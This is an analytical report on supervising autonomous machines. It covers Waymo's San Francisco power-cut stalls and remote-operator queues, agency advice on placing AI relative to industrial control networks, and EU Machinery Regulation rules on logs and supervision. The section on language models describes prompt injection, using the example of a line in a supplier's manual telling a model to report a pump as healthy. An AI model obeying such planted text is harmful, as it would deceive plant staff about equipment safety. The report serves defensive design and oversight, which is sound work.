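Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help to proceed, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both mistakenly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

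Waymo points out that the total includes cars stuck in traffic or behind other stationary vehicles, as well as those that stopped at dark lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. For the rest, a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews had moved two. The city's records list at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved cars, and the city thinks this is an undercount because its workers put more urgent tasks ahead of filling in reports.

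The commission asked how long the stops lasted before Waymo corrected them, but Waymo's filing doesn't give the durations, the number of requests or the time staff took to answer. At the January hearing, Waymo had claimed that even the number of stops was a trade secret, but it voluntarily disclosed that number three weeks later. San Francisco still had no access to the detailed data, which would show how long each car blocked a street and whether it stood near a fire station.

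No regulator appears to have published its own finding on what caused the stops. The commission's September draft of the *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) deals with permits, airports and new vehicle types, and its findings of fact don't cover the power cut. The city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the disruption caused by the cars from that caused by the loss of power. The explanation that requests overwhelmed the staff therefore comes mainly from Waymo, although the timing in the city's records fits it.

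Poor mobile coverage may have added to the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and doesn't mention the network.

### Six supervisors and 200 machines

Some invented numbers show how quickly a queue of this kind can form. Suppose six supervisors look after 200 machines and each request takes two minutes. Together they can handle three requests a minute. One event then makes all 200 machines ask within ten minutes. The supervisors answer 30 in that time, which leaves 170 waiting:

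170 ÷ 3 per minute ≈ 57 minutes

If the requests arrive evenly and the supervisors take them in order, the average machine waits about 28 minutes and the last one almost an hour. These estimates also assume that each machine sends only one request. A car that gets past one unlit traffic light may soon reach another, and if every machine sent two requests, the supervisors would need 133 minutes to handle them all instead of 67.

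The same team looks more than large enough on an ordinary day. If each machine sends one request every two hours, the supervisors receive 100 requests an hour and could handle 180, so they are busy 56% of the time. The surge adds only 200 requests to the usual 2,400 a day and raises that figure to 60%. A manager who looked at daily averages would hardly notice the day on which machines stood still for an hour.

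Averages are a fair guide to the team's workload when machines get into difficulty independently. The team would then receive about 17 requests in a typical ten minutes, and more than 30 only about once a week. But a power cut, a dust storm or a faulty software update affects every machine at once. An attacker could too, and might halt a whole site by confusing the machines' sensors, without breaking into any of them.

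| Arrangement | Answered in the first ten minutes | Still waiting | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six supervisors, two minutes per request | 30 | 170 | 57 minutes |
| Twelve supervisors, two minutes per request | 60 | 140 | 23 minutes |
| Six supervisors, 30 seconds per request | 120 | 80 | 7 minutes |
| Six supervisors, but only one machine in ten asks | 20 | None | None |

Avoiding any queue through staffing alone would take 40 supervisors, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. On-call staff would help if they could start within minutes.

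The invented team has one supervisor for every 33 machines. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43, and that some work as far away as the Philippines. It is unclear whether all 70 work at the same time. If they work in shifts, each operator on duty looks after many more cars. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the city's elected supervisors the ratio of operators to cars.

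### Fewer questions and faster answers

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights surge. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of the service, so an earlier warning could make a real difference. KQED and SFCTA report that Waymo also improved its staffing for major incidents, trained the people who answer the emergency line and began to sort problems by urgency. Waymo did not say how many staff it added.

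Marking a region amounts to answering one question for hundreds of cars at once. This removes the queue, but a mistaken answer affects all of them. A plant that did the same could limit the answer to one area and let it expire after an hour unless someone renewed it.

Sorting by urgency helps staff free a car that is blocking an ambulance, if they can tell which car that is. It may not be enough when the machines block one another. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Warehouse robots that share narrow aisles could have the same problem.

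California also changed its rules. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026). Local officials can order cars out of an emergency zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Emergency crews must have access to a manual override, and remote staff must meet new training and qualification standards. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

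The 30-second rule deals with hold times, but a company can answer the phone quickly and still be slow to move the car. An order to leave a zone may also fail to reach the cars if the disaster has taken down the mobile network. San Francisco had asked for broader emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and that companies test in joint exercises with the city.

Three days after the provisions took effect, Waymo cars again blocked streets, around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens stalled in the gridlock and several ran out of battery. Nobody has shown that a surge of requests was to blame, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the December remedies work. In November Waymo took the simpler precaution of pausing its Bay Area service before a forecast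 storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A plant can likewise pause its autonomous machines before planned work on its network or power supply.

### When nobody answers

A machine that can't reach its supervisor can stop, continue under limits set in advance, or let someone on site take over.

Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines generally stop when they lose radio contact with the system that assigns their routes. This rule suits a mine because the company controls the roads and keeps most people off them, and a stopped truck causes little harm beyond lost production. It also can't run into something that the control system is unable to warn it about. But a radio failure across the whole pit halts every truck at once.

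Stopping is less safe where a stationary machine can cause harm, as the delayed ambulance shows. A vehicle that stopped across a fire exit or under a crane would also create a danger. For some equipment, stopping is also the wrong response to a lost link. The Polish wind farms rightly kept generating after the grid operator could no longer monitor them.

The second option is to let the machine continue within fixed limits. A warehouse vehicle might be allowed to drive at walking pace to the nearest marked bay, but not to enter an area where people work. It can do this without contacting anyone, so the rule works however many machines lose contact. But the vehicle must be able to detect reliably whether it is within the limits. If it requested help because its camera was dirty, letting it continue could be worse than leaving it where it was. The limits should depend on why the machine requested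 help as well as on where it is.

Handing control to someone on site works only if someone is nearby, knows what to do and has a working control. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stuck car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Because the firefighters need the remote staff before they can take over, a surge of requests could also delay the handover.

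A control that works without the remote staff avoids this delay, but only if it works when needed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie said that, according to reports, the manual overrides "did not work as designed" on 4 July. The letter gives no technical explanation. An intruder could also use an override, so a plant might require a physical key and log each use. Its staff should practise using the override with the network switched off.

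For most industrial vehicles, a combination is probably best. The machine moves to a safe place if it can do so within its limits and stops there, and trained staff move it if it is in the way. The plant has to mark the safe places beforehand and make sure there are enough for the whole fleet.

### Does remote approval make machines safer?

The argument for remote approval is that a person may notice something the software has misjudged. Waiting unnecessarily is also often less dangerous than wrongly entering a junction, which can kill someone within a second. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and according to KQED the company reported no incidents at them. But Waymo didn't separate the crossings that staff approved from those the cars made alone, so the figure can't show that approval prevented any collisions.

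The evidence of delay is much stronger, and Waymo's response supports it. Its lawyer told the commission that the updates would make the cars more decisive and less reliant on remote staff. The company evidently concluded that at its current scale, some of the requests did more harm than good. Approval can still be useful for unusual and irreversible actions, such as restarting a furnace, because a supervisor who handles one such request an hour is unlikely to face a queue of 170.

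Remote staff also depend on what the machine sends them and have limited control over it. San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said they sometimes can't move a stalled car, according to KQED. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood doubted whether operators in the Philippines could assess an emergency in San Francisco, but Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the power cut. Distance probably matters less than whether operators can see beyond the car requesting help. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, describes lines of cars in which the first can't work out how to proceed and blocks the rest. An operator who handles each car's request separately may not realise that the cars are in a line.

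Approval can also become a habit. Waymo told the commission that without an expert review of each stop, it couldn't be sure its staff's help had been necessary. It published no figure for how often staff tell a car not to proceed. If 999 of every 1,000 requests were safe to approve, a supervisor handling 30 an hour would meet an unsafe one about once in 33 hours of work, and might well approve it without noticing. A backlog makes that mistake more likely. Cutting each request to 30 seconds shortened the imaginary queue from 57 minutes to seven, but left supervisors a quarter of the time to look at each picture.

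European law requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery, but a plant still has to find out whether its supervisors catch mistakes. It could mix a few test requests that should be rejected in with the real ones and count how many its staff approve. It should also rehearse a surge in which every machine sends a request at once. For each real request, the plant should log the question, the pictures the supervisor saw, the answer, and the times at which the request arrived and the supervisor opened it. Without those times, an investigator can't distinguish a careful decision from one made in four seconds with 170 machines waiting.

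## Government advice on putting AI inside or outside the control network

A supervisor has time to consider a maintenance forecast, but not every command in a fast control loop. How much a person can approve therefore depends on what the model does, as does much of the official advice on where to put it.

In December 2025 agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published principles for using AI in industrial plants. The agencies prefer plants to send selected data out of the control network, which links the controllers and their supervisory systems, to a model with no standing access to that network. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised that organisations using edge AI should process sensitive data locally where feasible. The two recommendations seem to conflict, but the Canadian Centre presumably sees no contradiction, since it co-wrote the 2025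 principles and lists them as further reading.

### Sending data out without letting anyone in

Under the arrangement that CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer, data would travel in four steps:

1. A computer in the control network selects the readings that the model needs, or calculates summaries of them.
2. It sends them to a storage area between the control network and the business network, where the plant records each transfer.
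3. The model collects the data from there.
4. The model's results go to staff, who decide whether to change anything on the equipment.

An intruder who takes over the model can read the data and falsify the forecasts, but gets no route to the controllers.

This protection depends on what the connection lets back in, because an outgoing connection can also carry commands inwards, as Siemens' remote access does. A plant that wants a stricter guarantee can install a data diode, hardware that physically carries data in only one direction. This blocks incoming software updates as well as commands.

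The agencies prefer that data flow only outward, but they allow exceptions. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, co-wrote the principles, and its summary of them recommends pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate" (NSA, 2025).

### Canada's preference for local processing

The Canadian Centre gives its advice on local processing under the heading of privacy. It asks organisations to trace what data each device collects and where it goes, and to use compact models to keep sensitive data on the device or the premises. If data must be processed elsewhere, it should go only to places the organisation has approved.

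CISA and ASD's ACSC have a similar concern and advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models, such as those in a public cloud. They warn that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government. They also point out that training can preserve information that would otherwise soon lose its value. A single pressure reading matters for a few seconds, but a model trained on a year of readings may, long afterwards, reveal how the plant operates.

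The 2025 advice on data flow is therefore mainly about who can get into the control network, while the Canadian advice is about how far sensitive data travels. A server at the plant but outside the control network satisfies both.

Sending data out also involves some local processing. A vibration sensor like the dairy's, which takes 3,400 two-byte readings a second in each of three directions, produces about 1.8 GB a day. Ten four-byte summary figures a minute add up to only 58 KB a day, but a computer near the machine has to calculate them.

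The 2025 principles also allow for some models inside the control network. They describe small models that run in controllers, and advise buyers to ask whether a product can work on the premises or without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They recommend that the contract specify when the plant can switch AI features off.

The advice still conflicts somewhat when another company owns the best model. A generator manufacturer might offer a cloud service that compares readings from hundreds of customers. A plant that only lets data flow outward could use it, with conditions on how the manufacturer handles the data. Under the Canadian advice, the plant would try a local model before sending sensitive readings away. A local model is more private, but if it is trained on one plant's generators, its training data may include very few failures.

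### A model that forecasts repairs

Predictive maintenance suits the outward-only arrangement well. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the fictional example of a company that wants to detect generator failures 30 days in advance, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. A 30-day forecast is just as useful if it arrives ten minutes late, so the model can run outside the control network with read-only access to the data. Staff can treat its recommendations like any other proposed change to the equipment.

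The only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure could be much worse, and keeping the model outside the network doesn't prevent it. An intruder could make a worn generator look healthy without sending it any commands. The agencies' more general advice helps here, because they want staff to learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or the sound of the machine.

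They also advise plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 100 generators, ten develop a fault each year, and the model checks every generator once a day. If 1% of the checks produce a false alarm, the staff receive about 365 false alarms and ten real ones a year, and they could learn to ignore the model even though it is right 99% of the time.

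### A model that sets the temperature

Suppose the dairy uses a model to save steam by adjusting the milk's target temperature every minute. Each new target has to reach the PLC, and a one-way link out of the network can't carry it there. The dairy can put the model inside the control network, or keep it outside and open a path for its commands.

If the model runs inside the control network, heating doesn't depend on an outside connection, but the dairy still needs an occasional inbound path for model updates. Staff can update a model that runs outside without touching the control network, but the path for its commands has to stay open all day.

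The dairy could limit that path to one number a minute and program the PLC to reject any target outside a range it has tested, such as 73 to 76 °C. A hijacked model could then waste steam but couldn't set a target low enough to underheat the milk. The range check is just as useful if the model runs inside the network, and it probably matters more than the model's location.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to decide when a person should step in. An operator at the dairy couldn't usefully approve 1,440 temperature changes a day, but could approve the range once, and again whenever engineers want to widen it. The Canadian Centre likewise lists physical fail-safes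 and human override among the priorities for a factory whose assembly robots run on learning software.

Whether a model advises or controls therefore explains most of the difference between the two recommendations. But an advisory model can also sit inside the network, since some controllers run models that only look for anomalies. The safety camera's 69 MB a second would be a reason to process pictures nearby even if the model only advised staff. Whether a model only advises also depends on how staff use it. If the dairy's staff replace a valve whenever the model recommends it, without checking, the model is making the decision even though it has no connection to the equipment.

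### Six safeguards and the failures they address

The two documents overlap much more on safeguards than on location.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | 2025 principles | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Nobody knows that a device contains a model | List AI components and whatever relies on them | Include rule-based automation; rank systems by the harm a failure could do |
| Network separation | An intruder moves from the model to the controllers | Send data outwards where possible | Limit traffic between AI and OT; watch for unauthorised commands |
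| Input and output logging | Nobody can tell what the model received or did | Record inputs, outputs and times | Record AI actions and human interventions in tamper-resistant logs |
| Distinct identity | The model's actions look like a person's | Give the AI its own identity in the logs | Unique identity, short-lived credentials, minimum access |
| Fallback to conventional control | The model drifts, fails or loses its data | Set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control | Confirm that a fallback exists and doesn't rely on the AI |
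| Independent stop | The AI, or the computer it runs on, doesn't respond | Plan how to bypass or replace the AI | Emergency stops, spring-return valves and kill switches, with regular tests |

The Canadian Centre includes rule-based automation in its inventory because an attacker can do harm without tampering with a learned model. Its example is a safety alarm that should sound at 150 pounds per square inch. If someone changes the setting to 500, the software still runs as written, but the alarm sounds far too late.

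Giving a model its own identity takes little effort but is easy to overlook. If the dairy's model changes the temperature through an engineer's account, the log will attribute the change to the engineer. A separate account also makes it possible to let the model change the temperature target but not the PLC's program. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, since one that expires after an hour is useless the next day.

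Fallback thresholds work better for control than for forecasting. A PLC can detect within seconds that the milk is too cool and return to a fixed target, but nobody can detect an error in a 30-day forecast that quickly. The sensible fallback for the dairy's valve monitor is the old schedule of replacing the valve every year. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, so they also need to practice manual fallback.

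An independent stop is the last protection. The dairy could fit a spring-return valve that sends milk back for reheating. A separate thermometer, wired to the valve and not to the PLC, holds the valve in the forward position while the milk is hot enough. If the milk cools or the power fails, the spring moves the valve and no underheated milk gets through. This works even if an intruder has taken over the model and the PLC and changed the permitted temperature range.

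### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and ASD's ACSC are far more cautious about language models than about the small predictive models in controllers. They strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in plants, chiefly because these models can produce plausible but false information. Engineers also usually build some randomness into the answers, so the same question can get different replies. It is also hard to establish why a model gave a particular answer.

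A safety system repeats the same simple check, so even rare mistakes add up. If a language model checked once a second whether the pressure was safe, and was wrong once in 10,000 checks, it would make a mistake about every 2.8 hours. An engineer can turn off the randomness in the model's output, but that only makes the output repeatable, not more accurate. A pressure switch is cheaper and faster, and engineers can test it.

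The advice does not rule out language models on the business network. The boundary is less clear when a technician asks a chatbot whether it is safe to open a valve. If the technician acts on the reply without checking it, the chatbot has in effect made a safety decision. A plant could reduce this risk by having the chatbot show the relevant page of the approved procedure instead of giving its own answer.

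The Canadian Centre recommends small language models as one way to keep sensitive data on the premises. It says that safety in plants should not depend solely on AI of any kind, but it doesn't repeat the warning about safety decisions. It also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, someone could add a line to a supplier's manual instructing the model to report a certain pump as healthy. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads the manual.

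The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* recommends layered defences and strict access controls for software agents. The advice isn't specific to industrial plants, but a language model that can change equipment settings would need both.

### Overloaded operators, old equipment and cost

Much of the published criticism comes from security vendors, not plant operators. *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely*, an article on the trade site Manufacturing.net, collects several reactions to the 2025 principles. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd warned that automated decisions will quickly overwhelm operators unless plants introduce AI in small steps. He also expects operators to fixate on the AI's alerts and lose sight of the wider system.

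The agencies acknowledge part of this problem by listing distraction from false alarms among the risks, and they want alarms to be rare and informative. But better alarms don't help when too many genuine requests arrive at once, as they did for Waymo's staff in San Francisco. Approval works for the generator forecast because a month is long enough for someone to inspect the machine.

In the same collection, Agnidipta Sarkar of ColorTokens objected that the principles give little guidance on containing an AI system after an attacker has compromised it. The objection is only partly fair, because outward-only data flow is a form of containment and the agencies advise plants to plan how they would bypass or replace the AI. These measures help less when the compromised model is inside the network and controls equipment, which is the case that worries Sarkar most.

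Later official advice goes further, though none of it appears to be a direct reply. In April 2026 CISA and the US departments of War and Energy published guidance on applying zero trust to OT, which takes account of old equipment and safety requirements. The Canadian Centre recommends defences that can automatically isolate a device or switch it to a safe mode, even when the cloud is out of reach. It suggests smaller organisations start with simple rules, such as quarantining a device that opens a new outgoing connection or suddenly uses much more processing power. Such a rule is reasonable for a valve monitor, but a false alarm on a gateway that controls a machine could stop production. The plant should therefore test the gateway's fallback before switching on automatic quarantine.

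The difficulty of changing old systems is a harder objection to answer. In The IT Nerd's 2026 article *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said of OT security reports in general, not these two documents, that they give good advice that plants needed 15 or 20 years ago. He said some old systems are hard to replace, and plants can't isolate some of them from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

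CISA and ASD's ACSC accept that plants with older equipment may have to redesign their systems to add AI securely, but they don't say who should pay. Adding models that only advise is manageable, because a plant can often copy readings from its existing database and leave the old controllers alone. Active control is much harder to add safely to a PLC that accepts commands from anyone on the network. Older plants therefore have a good reason to start with advisory models.

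Some industry groups want governments to help with the cost. The OT Cyber Coalition's November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to the US Congress and administration. According to The IT Nerd, the recommendations include protection for equipment that cannot be patched and better funding for operators with few resources.

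Other companies welcomed the 2025 principles. Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal praised the emphasis on detecting unusual behaviour. Darktrace sells this kind of detection and contributed to the document. April Lenhard of Qualys took the principles to mean that AI should be "an extra set of eyes" and not "an unsupervised pair of hands". Lenhard's description summarises the advice on forecasting well, but not the passages on models in controllers.

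### Voluntary advice and weak evidence of its use

CISA and ASD's ACSC state that following their principles is voluntary. The Canadian Centre presents its guidance as a practical baseline. A plant can still make parts of either document binding on a supplier by writing them into a purchase contract.

A day after the principles were published, WaterISAC, the American water industry's information-sharing body, passed them on to its members in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). No public study appears to have measured how many plants follow either document, or whether those that do have fewer incidents.

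The survey evidence is indirect and discouraging. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. The survey took place within eight months of the 2025 principles and has no earlier figures for comparison, so it can't show whether the advice changed anything. It also mainly covered AI that defends plants against attackers, rather than AI that runs machines. Nozomi Networks sells such defences, co-sponsored the survey and contributed to the principles.

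Manual fallback looks weak too. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. A failed model doesn't always force a plant to work by hand, because the ordinary automation may still be running. The dairy, for example, could return to a fixed temperature. But if an attack also disables the controllers, as at the Polish heating plant, manual operation may be the only option.

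Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are adding security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells that monitoring, but the argument is compatible with Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI*, which reports that the organisations furthest ahead with AI have modern networks and mature security, and that these conditions are not yet widespread.

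Many operators haven't followed much older and simpler advice. In *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, Greig (2026) reports that attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were connected to the internet unnecessarily or had default passwords, and some had no password. In October 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition responded by asking CISA for a binding directive on OT security. The directive would cover US federal agencies' equipment, so privately owned factories and power stations would not have to follow it.

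## What European law requires machines to record and supervisors to control

Plants can ignore the agencies' advice, but the machines they buy will have to meet binding rules. From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a new machine in Europe must follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Its Annex III sets requirements on software changes, logs, lost connections and remote supervision. Two related European laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products that contain software.

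| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

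The Machinery Regulation places its duties on manufacturers, not on the companies that use the machines. But a plant counts as the manufacturer if it builds a machine for its own use or substantially modifies one it bought. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't plan it, it makes the machine more dangerous, and it requires either new protective devices that change the safety controls or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A plant that replaced the fence around an old robot with a camera would probably take on the manufacturer's duties. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" in drafting official guidance on substantial modification.

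### Evidence of software changes

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III deals with accidental and deliberate corruption. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine's compliance depends on, and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not. A similar rule covers hardware that gives access to critical software, which could include a debugging port.

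The imagined safety camera should record the installation of a new model and any change in the score at which it reports a person. It is sensible to record legitimate changes too, because changes an intruder makes through an engineer's account look legitimate.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to log interventions and the versions of safety software loaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. The rule applies to conventional controllers as well as learned models. Because the five years run from an upload, it is unclear how long the log must cover an intervention that changed a setting without loading software.

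Different files can share a version number, so a manufacturer would do better to also log a digest of each file. Neither section explicitly requires a copy of the log to be kept outside the machine. In Poland, the attackers wiped devices along with the records on them. An authority might decide that a log isn't adequately protected if an intruder can erase it, but Annex III doesn't state whether logs count as critical data.

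Manufacturers have had little time to work with official explanations. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the Commission's expert group endorsed a chapter on these security rules on 5 November 2026, 11 weeks before the rules apply. The guide isn't binding.

### A year of decisions by "self-evolving" machines

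Section 1.2.1 has further requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not go beyond its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

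The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only machines that keep learning while they work. That would exempt a camera whose model weights stay fixed between updates, and probably most industrial vision systems. On a wide reading, it covers any safety function developed through machine learning. Another annex refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", which gives the wide reading some support but doesn't settle the matter.

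Experts haven't settled the question either. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions, and according to IBF Solutions the draft chapter still lacked full approval in October. The choice also affects how manufacturers get a product approved. Self-evolving safety systems need an assessment by an independent body, while manufacturers can certify many other machines themselves. The rest of this section assumes the safety camera falls under the one-year rule.

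### Who can read the records

The five-year log and the one-year records both serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. This is usually a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale comply with the law. These provisions do not give the plant, an injured worker, an insurer or a national incident team such as CERT Polska a right to access the log or the records.

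The word "exclusively" could mean that the manufacturer doesn't have to produce the records for anyone else, or that nobody may use them for anything else. The first is more plausible, because Section 1.1.9 requires the machine to show its safety software at all times and doesn't limit who may look. It would be odd if the plant could see the current version but not earlier ones. However, a manufacturer that didn't want to share the records could encrypt them and rely on the second reading. A plant should therefore use the purchase contract to secure access to the records in a format it can read without the manufacturer's help. Courts and labour inspectors may have separate powers under national law.

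The authority may never make a request. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission described market surveillance authorities as under-resourced. An authority also has to know that something went wrong, and the staff at the smaller Polish heating plant didn't realise it had been attacked.

Even a diligent authority may have a different aim from an accident investigator. It checks whether the camera meets the requirements, and a camera that meets them all can still fail to detect a person.

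*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), gives an invented example. A forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage and the driver has to stop the vehicle. No record lets the driver or a safety representative find out why the brake didn't engage. If the braking system counted as self-evolving, the one-year rule would require a record, but it wouldn't give either of them the right to see it.

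### Storing a year of the safety camera

At 30 pictures a second, the safety camera makes 946 million decisions a year. If each decision record takes one kilobyte, a year of records takes 0.95 TB and fits on one ordinary drive. The pictures, at 2.3 MB each, take about 2,200 TB, which would fill about 110 drives of 20 TB. A plant with twenty such cameras would need about 44,000 TB to store a year of pictures.

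The Machinery Regulation requires "data on the safety related decision-making process" but doesn't list what that includes. It probably doesn't include the picture, because lawmakers would likely have said so if they had meant to require petabytes of storage for one camera. Someone could still argue that the picture is part of the process. The table gives some intermediate options.

| Kept for a year | Storage | What an investigator can establish |
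|---|---|---|
| One-kilobyte record of each decision | 0.95 TB | Output, score, model version and action |
| One raw picture a minute | 1.2 TB | General conditions, such as poor light or a dirty lens |
| Raw pictures for the closest 0.1% of decisions | 2.2 TB | Why the model hesitated, but not why it was confidently wrong |
| Video compressed to 10 megabits per second | 39 TB | Whether a person was visible; an exact replay isn't possible |
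| Every raw picture | 2,200 TB | Everything the model received, with an exact replay |

Suppose the arm strikes a worker, and the record for that moment is "no person, score 0.04, full speed". If the camera chained its records and sent checkpoints elsewhere, the investigator can be confident that nobody altered the entry. But the entry would be the same whether the model missed a clearly visible worker, a pallet hid the worker, dirt covered the lens or someone had put a misleading pattern in view. The plant should withdraw the model in the first case, but in the second it should move the camera, because a new model wouldn't help.

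Without the picture, the investigator also can't rerun the model or cover parts of the scene to see what misled it, and the developers can't check whether their next version would have recognised the worker.

A one-kilobyte record has room for a thumbnail of the picture. At 32 by 20 pixels, the thumbnail would take 640 bytes and would show whether the lens was covered. But a distant person who is 90 pixels tall in the original would be one and a half pixels tall in the thumbnail, which is too small to show whether anyone was there.

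Saving ten minutes of raw video whenever the light curtain or the emergency stop halts the arm is more useful, and 24 clips a year would fit in another terabyte. The one-year rule does not clearly require these clips, and a plant that records its workers must also comply with data protection law.

The two retention periods differ. Three years after an accident, the log should still show which version of the safety software the camera had, but the camera may have deleted its records of that version's decisions. Anyone who suspects a machine was at fault should therefore copy its decision records as soon as possible.

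### When the connection fails

Under section 1.2.6, neither an interruption in the power supply or network connection nor the return of the connection must lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, change its settings in an uncontrolled way or fail to stop when the command has already been given. Its protective devices must stay effective or stop the machine.

A machine that loses its connection doesn't always have to stop. The robot that slows down when the "all clear" messages stop meets the requirement, and a machine that carries on safely under local control could too.

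The rules are stricter for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse vehicle. Section 3.3 requires its control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. Section 3.2.4 requires a supervisory function "where relevant", and the machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. (Waymo's taxis would be outside these rules even in Europe, because the Regulation excludes motor vehicles.)

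These two rules are separate conditions, and the vehicle has to meet both. It must be able to keep people safe without help, and it needs a supervisor in order to operate. Its sensors and brakes have to prevent a collision within a fraction of a second, which no remote supervisor could do. The supervisor deals with situations that the designers didn't foresee, such as a flooded aisle. The vehicle therefore needs the supervisory function even when its sensors work, and a supervisor's order to start can't make up for a failed obstacle sensor.

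It is harder to say when the function counts as "active". The definition describes surveillance that is remote and "non permanent", so a supervisor presumably doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. The function may count as active as long as the link works and an alert would reach someone. If so, a broken link makes the function inactive and the vehicle has to stop operating.

A vehicle that stops as soon as the link breaks might block a fire exit, and section 1.2.6 forbids a broken link from leading to a hazardous situation. Driving to the nearest marked bay would avoid this, but it is allowed only if the drive doesn't count as operating. The Machinery Regulation mentions a move to a safe position only as something the supervisor can order. The sensible interpretation is that the vehicle must end its work and may drive to safety under its own safety functions. Official guidance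 could confirm this, but according to IBF Solutions its chapter on autonomous mobile machines was still unfinished in November 2026.

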